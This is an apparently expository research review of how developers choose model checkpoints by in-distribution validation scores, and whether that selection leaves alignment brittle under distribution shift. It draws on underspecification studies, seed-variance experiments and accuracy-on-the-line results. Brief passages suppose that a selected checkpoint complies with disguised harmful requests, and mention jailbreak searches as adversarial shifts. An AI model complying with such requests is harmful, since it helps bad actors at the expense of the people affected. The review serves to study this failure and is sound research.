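# Choosing models by in-distribution validation, and its effect on alignment under distribution shift

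## How training pipelines choose one model from many

Model selection is the step at which developers keep one trained model out of several. They usually choose by a score on held-out examples that resemble the training data. This practice is old, and it works well for predicting how a model will do on more examples of the same kind. But language models receive many inputs that look nothing like their training data, and developers want behaviour such as honesty or refusing to help with a crime to hold on those inputs too. A model has brittle alignment if its intended behaviour holds on familiar inputs but fails on others. Whether the usual way of choosing models makes brittle alignment more likely depends a good deal on what developers choose between and which score they use.

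### Basic terms

Training adjusts a model's numerical weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training data. One training effort can produce many different models. Developers can save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, partway through a run or at its end. They can also do several runs with different hyperparameters or seeds. A hyperparameter is a setting that developers fix before a run starts, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Each checkpoint that developers could keep from any of these runs is a candidate.

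Developers divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights on training data, compare candidates on validation data (also called development data), and measure the winner on test data used in neither step. For example, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) chose learning rates by accuracy on 4,500 mathematics problems, none of them in the benchmark MATH-500, and then reported results on MATH-500. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of language models that act as agents in text-based household games, used the same procedure. Each fine-tuning run produced 16 checkpoints, every checkpoint played 96 development games eight times, and only the one with the highest success rate played the 134 test games, none of which overlapped with the development games.

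In-distribution data come from the same source as a model's training data and are sampled in the same way. In-distribution validation means scoring candidate models on held-out data of this kind. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it later receives. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat in-distribution validation as a sort of contract that supports a guarantee only about average performance on future data from the training distribution. To check other required behaviour, developers need stress tests, which are evaluations with inputs built to probe that behaviour.

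Selection itself fits in one line. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a finite set of candidates, $D_{\text{val}}$ the validation data and $s$ the score. Developers keep

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; s(c; D_{\text{val}}),$$

that is, the candidate with the highest score. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the rule in this form for checkpoints. When the score is validation loss, lower is better and the rule takes the minimum. For a language model, validation loss is the average negative log-likelihood of reference text: the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given those before it, and the loss is the mean of minus the logarithms of these probabilities. Developers may instead have each checkpoint generate answers and count the correct ones, or simply keep the last checkpoint, which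 needs no validation data at all. The choice is not trivial. Across 75 fine-tuning runs, Chang and colleagues found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. Nor is it free of luck, since with a small validation set the top scorer owes part of its lead to the particular examples in the set. This is why the test data must be separate.

### Where the choices fall in an alignment pipeline

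*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline as supervised fine-tuning, then reward model training, then reinforcement learning. The paper's own method replaces the last two stages with one. Developers choose between candidate models at every stage.

| Stage | What developers choose between | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Checkpoints, or averages of several checkpoints | Average over capability benchmarks |
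| Supervised fine-tuning | Data mixes, learning rates, checkpoints, seeds | Validation loss, reward model score, or benchmark average |
| Reward model training | Learning rates, seeds | Performance on held-out preference pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning rate, β, stopping point | Reward on held-out prompts, or accuracy on held-out problems |
| Direct preference optimization | Learning rate, β, checkpoints, seeds | Loss on held-out preference pairs, or benchmark average |
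| Best-of-n sampling | The number n, and then single responses | Reward model score |

The first stage is pretraining on a large body of text, and developers already choose between models at the end of it. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an open model from Nvidia, developers averaged the weights of recent checkpoints and compared the averages with the original checkpoints on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reading. They used one of the averages as the base model for alignment.

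**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to imitate demonstrations of good responses. Developers have long distrusted validation loss, the obvious score for choosing among fine-tuned models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant on which many later pipelines draw. Its fine-tuned models began to overfit on validation loss after one pass through the demonstrations, but further passes improved both the reward model's score and human ratings. OpenAI therefore trained for 16 passes and chose the final fine-tuned models by reward model score on validation prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses benchmarks instead. Average scores on its evaluation suite ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five seeds of the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 70.0 to 72.6 across three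 seeds of the 70-billion-parameter model. The developers kept the best run at each size.

**Reward model training.** A reward model $r_\phi$ assigns a number to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its training data are pairs of responses in which an annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model of preference supposes that the probability of this preference is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is then

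$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which falls as the model scores preferred responses further above rejected ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten seeds, and kept the reward model that did best on the development part of the validation set. They tried so many seeds because the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer both affected the result. For this comparison they used only the labels in which annotators had expressed high confidence.

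The InstructGPT team also tested its reward models under a mild distribution shift, a change of annotators. The models predicted the preferences of the annotators who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. This result is reassuring only about changes of annotator, which are a much smaller shift than changes in the kind of request.

**Reinforcement learning.** The model that produces responses, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, learns to raise the reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

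$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. A policy that moves far from them can score well while its true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. The summarization team used β = 0.05 and the InstructGPT team used β = 0.02. Some settings are chosen without a formal search. For example, the summarization team set its learning rates for this stage after a little experimentation and some rough extrapolation from model size.

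The reference model is almost always the one that supervised fine-tuning produced (Cha and Cho, 2025, *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*), so the choice of fine-tuned model affects later training. If that model gives almost no probability to a desirable response, the penalty on that response becomes very large, and a high reward may not overcome it.

Some pipelines now also reward the policy for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. In *Olmo 3* (2025), another open pipeline, this kind of reinforcement learning follows direct preference optimization. Its developers ran the same reinforcement learning with and without the preference stage first, and including that stage gave consistently better benchmark scores.

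**Direct preference optimization (DPO).** This method trains the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues solved this expression for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The awkward normalizing constant cancels, because only the difference between two rewards matters, and what remains is

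$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing this loss makes preferred responses more likely, relative to the reference model, than rejected ones.

Developers choose β in different ways. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) used purely in-distribution validation, splitting the test portion of a preference dataset in half and using one half to tune learning rate, batch size and β. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) swept four learning rates and two values of β for each dataset, kept the best checkpoint, then trained five seeds of the winning configuration and kept the best of those. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues,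 2026) reports that published recipes commonly rely on a fixed suite of capability benchmarks. In its own experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points in chat quality, which corresponds to an 84.5% chance that the best model beats the worst in a head-to-head comparison. The worst settings left the model worse than it started. Validation loss was a poor guide to choosing among candidates. On a scale where 0 is the best available candidate and 1 is the worst, the candidate with the lowest loss scored between 0.50 and 0.62 on average, depending on the benchmarks.

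**Best-of-n sampling.** Developers can also leave the policy's weights alone, draw $n$ responses from it and return the one that the reward model scores highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_k \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x, y_k).$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling has the same form as model selection, but it chooses among responses instead of models. The number of samples, $n$, controls how far the outputs move from the original policy, much as β does. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence from that policy. With 16 samples the bound is about 1.8 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), so the outputs stay fairly close to the original policy's.

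### The argument in five premises

The worry about brittle alignment takes these practices and adds several claims about what follows from them.

1. Developers choose between candidates by in-distribution scores.
2. Many candidates have nearly the same score.
3. Candidates with nearly the same score behave differently under distribution shift.
4. The differences include behaviour that alignment is meant to secure.
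5. Some practicable selection criterion would pick better candidates.

The claim about in-distribution scores is only roughly true. A benchmark suite is not a random sample of the training data, but it can come close to one in effect because developers adjust the training data to raise benchmark scores. The *Tulu 3* team, for example, added and removed datasets to improve lagging skills, and chose its preference data partly by average performance on development evaluations. One clear exception is *Paritok-4B* (2026), a model that shortens the context given to coding agents. Its developers compared their last five checkpoints on data from outside the training distribution, and the scores were within 3 points of each other on one accuracy measure. They then released a checkpoint other than the top scorer, because it was the only one that passed all four tests on real workloads.

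Near-ties are common but not universal. The five smaller Tülu 3 seeds had nearly identical average scores, but the three larger ones did not, and a 295-point Elo gap is not a tie. Developers can easily catch a model ruined by a bad learning rate. It is harder to choose among the good candidates that remain after they discard the bad ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many such models that behave differently outside the training distribution.

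The usual score covers some of the behaviour that alignment is for. The Tülu 3 average, for example, includes a safety score as one of its twelve parts. When the team removed safety data from the smaller model's fine-tuning, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while scores on most other skills barely changed. That drop lowers a twelve-part average by about 1.5 points, which is less than the spread between seeds of the larger model. A developer who looked only at the average could easily mistake a serious loss of safety for the effect of an unlucky seed.

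A better criterion would have to be available before release and practical to run on every candidate. Once developers use a stress test to choose a model, that test becomes validation data, and they need a new one to evaluate the chosen model.

### Two versions of the worry

In the weaker version, the validation score doesn't predict robustness among the good candidates, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Suppose ten checkpoints have almost equal scores, and nine refuse a harmful request disguised in an unfamiliar way while one complies. Developers who choose by score then have about a one in ten chance of releasing the checkpoint that complies. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this failure to underspecification. The candidates may well include a suitable model, but the procedure has no way to identify it.

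In the stronger version of the problem, the brittle candidate scores higher. Suppose one checkpoint complies with every request, and this raises its score slightly because the validation prompts contain few requests that a model ought to refuse. Developers who select by score will then choose it every time, so they would do better to choose at random. D'Amour and colleagues describe a related conflict in medicine. A system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so the best-scoring model had to use them, but they would be absent wherever the system was meant to help make the diagnosis.

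If the conflict lies in the data, models trained in the same way with different seeds should all share the defect. If the pipeline is instead underspecified, those models should have similar validation scores but behave differently under stress tests. Higher validation scores may also go with greater robustness, in which case choosing models by validation score does some good and is less of a concern.

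The remedies differ too. If the weaker version holds, developers can use a stress test to choose among candidates with nearly equal validation scores. If the stronger version holds, they have to accept a lower validation score to get the more robust model, so they need enough confidence in the stress test to justify that choice.

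## Models with equal validation scores can behave differently elsewhere

Near-ties in validation would be harmless if the tied models behaved alike on every input. D'Amour and colleagues found that they often do not, in image recognition, language processing and medicine. Their account starts from the set of models that a pipeline could return. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the models that an architecture can express, $P$ the training distribution and $\ell$ the loss on a single example. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss on new data from $P$:

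$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains the models whose risk is about as low as the pipeline can reach. D'Amour and colleagues leave "about" informal, but a tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes it explicit:

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models with equal in-distribution validation scores. This is harmless by itself, since large networks can usually fit their training data with many different weights. It becomes a problem when the models rely on different patterns in the data, because in-distribution validation cannot distinguish them.

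Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. The standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the transmission rate and the average infectious period. Early on, cases grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A high transmission rate with a short infectious period can therefore produce the same early case counts as a lower rate with a longer period. Two forecasts that fitted these counts identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value. Epidemiologists solve this problem with a different kind of data, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

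Structural conflict is a different failure, because a model that ignores the misleading feature, such as the ink marks on skin lesions, scores too low in validation to belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$.

### A core feature and a shortcut

Suppose a model has to predict a yes-or-no label from two features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature matches the label 95% of the time, both in training and after a distribution shift. The shortcut also matches it 95% of the time in training, but only 50% after the shift, which is no better than chance. The two features err independently. Model A uses only the core feature, and model B uses only the shortcut.

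Both models have an expected validation accuracy of 95%. They disagree on 9.5% of inputs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), and each is right on half of those. Each model is therefore equally likely to score higher on a particular validation set, and the selected model's accuracy after the shift is equally likely to be 95% or 50%.

Now let the shortcut match the label 97% of the time in training, and leave everything else as it was. B is right where A is wrong on 4.85% of inputs (0.97 × 0.05), and A is right where B is wrong on 2.85% (0.95 × 0.03). B's expected lead is thus 2 percentage points. On $n$ validation examples the standard error of that lead is

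$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0485 + 0.0285 - 0.02^2}{n}},$$

or about 0.9 points when $n$ is 1,000. The lead is then 2.3 standard errors, and B wins about 99% of the time. This is the stronger version.

The table gives the chance that developers keep B and the average accuracy, after the shift, of the model they keep, assuming they break exact ties at random.

| Validation examples | Shortcut matches 95% in training: chance of keeping B | Average accuracy after the shift | Shortcut matches 97% in training: chance of keeping B | Average accuracy after the shift |
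|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 72.5% | 76% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 72.5% | 99% | 50.5% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 72.5% | over 99.9999% | 50% |

Collecting more validation data doesn't solve this problem, as the table shows. When the features are equally reliable in training, both scores approach 95% as the validation set grows, and developers remain equally likely to choose either model. When the shortcut is more reliable, extra data make them more likely to choose the wrong model. The small validation set does better in this case because noise sometimes gives A the higher score. Developers need data in which the shortcut no longer works. With only 20 labelled examples from after the shift, they would choose A more than 99.9% of the time in either case.

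The result also depends on the selection criterion. Suppose features A and B each match the label 95% of the time in training, and a model uses both, giving a confident answer where they agree and even odds where they disagree. Its accuracy is still 95%, because it does no better than chance where the features disagree, but its validation loss is 0.083 nats, against 0.199 for a model that uses A or B alone. After the shift, its accuracy falls to 72.5%. The same data therefore leave the pipeline underspecified if developers select by accuracy, but create a structural conflict if they select by validation loss.

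Real models trained with different random seeds have nearly the same underlying accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changing only the seed. He then split the test set in half. The runs in the top quarter on one half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

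Jordan also trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Their validation scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points. To estimate how much the models' true accuracy varied, he subtracted the variance expected if each model's errors on different images were independent. The remaining standard deviation was 0.034 points, which implies that more than 90% of the variance in scores between seeds was noise. A larger validation set would reduce this noise and show more clearly that the models are nearly tied. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings, the same models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.257 points, more than seven times the 0.034 points on ImageNet.

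Choosing a seed by validation score does help when training is very unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, an early language model, training was so unstable that true in-distribution accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 2.08 points. The best-scoring seeds were therefore better models, at least on inputs like the training data.

### Three kinds of stress test

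D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides ordinary held-out data into groups and compares a model's performance across them. It requires group labels but no new inputs. A shifted test measures average performance on data from a different distribution, which developers can create by altering the original inputs or collecting new ones in a different way. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, the researchers swapped "a man" for "a woman" in a sentence and measured how much this changed the model's score for the sentence's similarity to one about a doctor.

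Developers of a language model assistant could compare refusal rates across languages (a stratified test), try a kind of harmful request that was absent from training (a shifted test), or reword a single request and check whether the response changes (a contrastive test). A shifted test gives an average, which can hide the pattern responsible for a failure. A contrastive test can isolate that pattern, but only if someone thought to test for it.

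D'Amour and colleagues test whether a pipeline is underspecified by retraining the model several times and varying only choices that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. They confirm that the models have nearly equal in-distribution scores, then give them all the same stress tests. They look for a spread in stress-test scores that is large compared with the in-distribution spread, that validation scores do not predict, and that reflects systematic differences between models rather than sampling noise. This method finds only some of the variation. An ordinary hyperparameter sweep also changes learning rates and batch sizes, and the researchers expect that these changes would reveal a far larger set of near-optimal models.

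### Large failures and smaller differences in vision

In vision, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. They tested the models under distribution shift on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the ImageNet validation images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

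| Evaluation | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Across copies of ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as in validation. On ObjectNet it is only about twice as large, but copies with similar average accuracy can still disagree about many individual images. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes.

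Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, welcomed the framing in his *Alignment Newsletter* but did not find these experiments very compelling. The largest standard deviation, 2.4 points, was an outlier, and even that did not seem huge to him given how much the inputs had changed. His objection is reasonable, because ResNet-50 lost 56 points of accuracy on pixelated images whichever seed the researchers used, while the best of 50 copies would probably beat the average copy by only about 5 points. Most of the loss of accuracy was common to all the copies, so no selection criterion could have avoided it.

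Shah nonetheless thinks that underspecification is the main issue behind concerns about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model has the objective its developers intended. Two models with different objectives could behave identically throughout training. The vision results are relevant here only by analogy, because they concern accuracy on damaged or unusual images.

### Larger differences in language

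The differences are much larger when a stress test isolates a single rule. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On held-out data from the training distribution, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

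The researchers then tested the 100 models on HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on superficial cues such as word overlap. A sentence often implies another made of the same words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, the models ranged from 0% to 66% correct. A developer who chose by validation score could have ended up with a model anywhere in that range.

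These models are real counterparts of models A and B. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that uses syntax and another that treats a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. It also reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups lie in separate basins (regions of low loss in the space of possible weights).

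A stress test could have identified the best of the 100 models, but making a good one would have needed different training. Even the best was far from reliable on the swapped sentences, where random guessing would have scored 50%. The seed also mattered mostly for one kind of example, since performance was reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS.

D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining seeds by pretraining five copies of BERT and fine-tuning each one 20 times. The pretraining seed also affected performance on the stress tests, so developers who fine-tune a single base model see only part of the variation. Validation accuracy had almost no rank correlation with accuracy on HANS (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). It correlated more strongly with robustness to spelling errors (0.40 and 0.43), so the validation score is informative about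 some shifts.

They used the same design to study gender stereotypes. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, all 100 models' ratings had correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation matched the actual share of women in each job, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models did not show much stronger associations, which suggests that a model can do the task well without relying on the stereotype.

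Results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated, so passing one is little evidence that a model will pass another. In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues help explain this with a theoretical analysis of a simple network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. Two such networks with different random weights have practically the same in-distribution error, but a small shift in the inputs, designed against one of them, can triple its error and leave the other almost unaffected. A test aimed at one model's weakness can therefore easily miss another's.

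### Medicine, speech and safety

The medical case studies are smaller but concern models designed for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence from a model that identifies skin conditions is weaker. Its accuracy varied between copies within several skin types, but the variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one of them.

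Their study of kidney injury comes closest to separating underspecification from structural conflict. The model predicts the injury from hospital records, which include the time of day at which staff ordered blood tests. That time partly reflects hospital routine, which may differ elsewhere. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, performance fell by different amounts for different copies of the model. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well in distribution, so developers could remove the reliance on it without lowering their validation score.

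Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, using six random seeds. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. With six seeds, this would happen one time in six even if the two error rates were unrelated, so it is only weak evidence that choosing the best validation score favors models that do worse under distribution shift.

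Ginjala and colleagues also checked whether a larger test set would make the differences between seeds disappear. They expanded their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The margin of error for each model's gap between accent groups became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed, which showed that the differences were real.

Changing the training data reduced the effect of the random seed relative to that of a design choice, how heavily the model compresses audio. The seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons of fairness between groups when models were trained on 460 hours of clear speech, but in only 6 when they were trained on 960 hours that included less clear recordings. The variety of the data may matter more than the amount, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech had increased the variation between seeds.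 The experiment was too small to settle this.

Safety behaviour can also depend on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on ordinary instructions, with all safety-related examples removed, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, this share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, although random sampling of the responses may account for part of the gap. Fine-tuning raised the average share substantially for both models, so here again much of the harm was common to all the seeds. Fraser and colleagues did not report validation scores for these runs, so we can't tell whether the safer and less safe models had equal scores. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* shows that reward models can perform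 similarly in distribution and still give very different rewards to the responses of policies trained with them.

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and larger ones may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds assign to each token. These probabilities became more similar again late in training in larger models, but never did in smaller ones. The agreement was weaker for infrequent tokens and content words. Models could therefore agree closely on average over ordinary text and still differ on rare inputs.

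Within single studies, the evidence on whether larger models vary less is mixed. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with a speech model four times as large, its spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice, where the smaller model's spread had been 8.57. But they used only three seeds for the larger model, and three runs usually span a narrower range than six.

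## When in-distribution accuracy does predict accuracy under shift

The failures on HANS and on corrupted photographs came from tests that researchers built to be hard. On many other shifts, models with equal validation scores perform almost equally well, and models with higher validation scores perform better. If this were true of all shifts, developers who choose by in-distribution validation would already be keeping their most robust candidate, and the third premise of the argument about brittle alignment would be false.

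### A line through thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution and again on data from a second distribution, then plotted one against the other. They first rescaled both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On these axes most of the plots showed a nearly straight line:

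$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b,$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}$ is in-distribution accuracy. Researchers call this pattern accuracy-on-the-line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in (rescaled) shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
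| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
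| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In some of their experiments, Miller and colleagues varied things that developers choose between. They changed model size, regularization and optimizer settings, tested networks after every epoch (a full pass through the training data), and trained on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. In each case the models stayed on the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. On these shifts, then, choosing a checkpoint or hyperparameter setting by validation accuracy also works well for the shifted data.

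Models on the line keep the same order of accuracy after the shift. But the line usually lies below the diagonal, so even the best model loses accuracy, and may lose too much for its intended use.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple theoretical case. Inputs with label $y = \pm 1$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The shift rescales the mean by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and also adds $\beta\Delta$ to the mean, where $\Delta$ is a random direction. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, a short calculation gives

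$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero, of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and every classifier falls near the same line. This result requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses $\Delta$, the last term can be large and differ between models. People who search for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, choose inputs in roughly this way.

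The same study also found large exceptions. In Camelyon17, a model must detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced it.

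Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory had predicted. Probably no one could have guessed from looking at the images that fog would preserve the linear relation and Gaussian noise would not.

Pretraining can also change the relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images. On the wildlife photographs they followed a different line, and the relation varied with the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used in fine-tuning. Language model developers nearly always fine-tune a pretrained model, so they can't assume that models trained with different hyperparameters all lie on one line.

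### Why the line says little about the best candidates

Even a very strong correlation across all models may be of little help in choosing among the few that a developer would consider releasing. Suppose that shifted accuracy rises one point for every point of in-distribution accuracy, and that models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the candidates' in-distribution accuracies are spread evenly over a range of $w$ points, their standard deviation is $w/\sqrt{12}$, and the correlation between the two accuracies is

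$$r = \frac{w/\sqrt{12}}{\sqrt{w^2/12 + 2^2}}.$$

The last column of the table gives the chance that a candidate at the top of the range still beats one at the bottom after the shift, if the scatter is normally distributed.

| Range of in-distribution accuracy | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer is better after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 35 points | 0.98 | over 99.99% |
| 10 points | 0.82 | 99.98% |
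| 2 points | 0.28 | 76% |
| 0.5 points | 0.07 | 57% |

The line is the same in every row. It separates good models from bad ones almost perfectly when the candidates span 35 points, but only slightly better than chance when they span half a point. With ten candidates in the half-point range, the one with the highest validation score should be about 0.2 points better than average after the shift, whereas the one that is most accurate after the shift would be about 3 points better than average.

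Even if the line fit more tightly, with an $R^2$ of 0.995 over the same 35-point range, the scatter would be about 0.7 points, and the correlation among candidates within half a point of each other would be only 0.2. Part of that scatter would be sampling error in the test sets, which no selection criterion can exploit.

Among models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, a low correlation between that accuracy and accuracy under shift is not alarming by itself. If their accuracies under shift scatter by 0.7 points, choosing arbitrarily among them loses very little accuracy. The loss becomes serious when the scatter is large, as on Camelyon17 and HANS.

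### Cases where the better score goes with the worse model

Near-ties and large scatter make validation scores less useful for choosing a model, but they don't make higher scores go with lower accuracy after the shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this more serious problem in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs. For most of the ten networks, longer training raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

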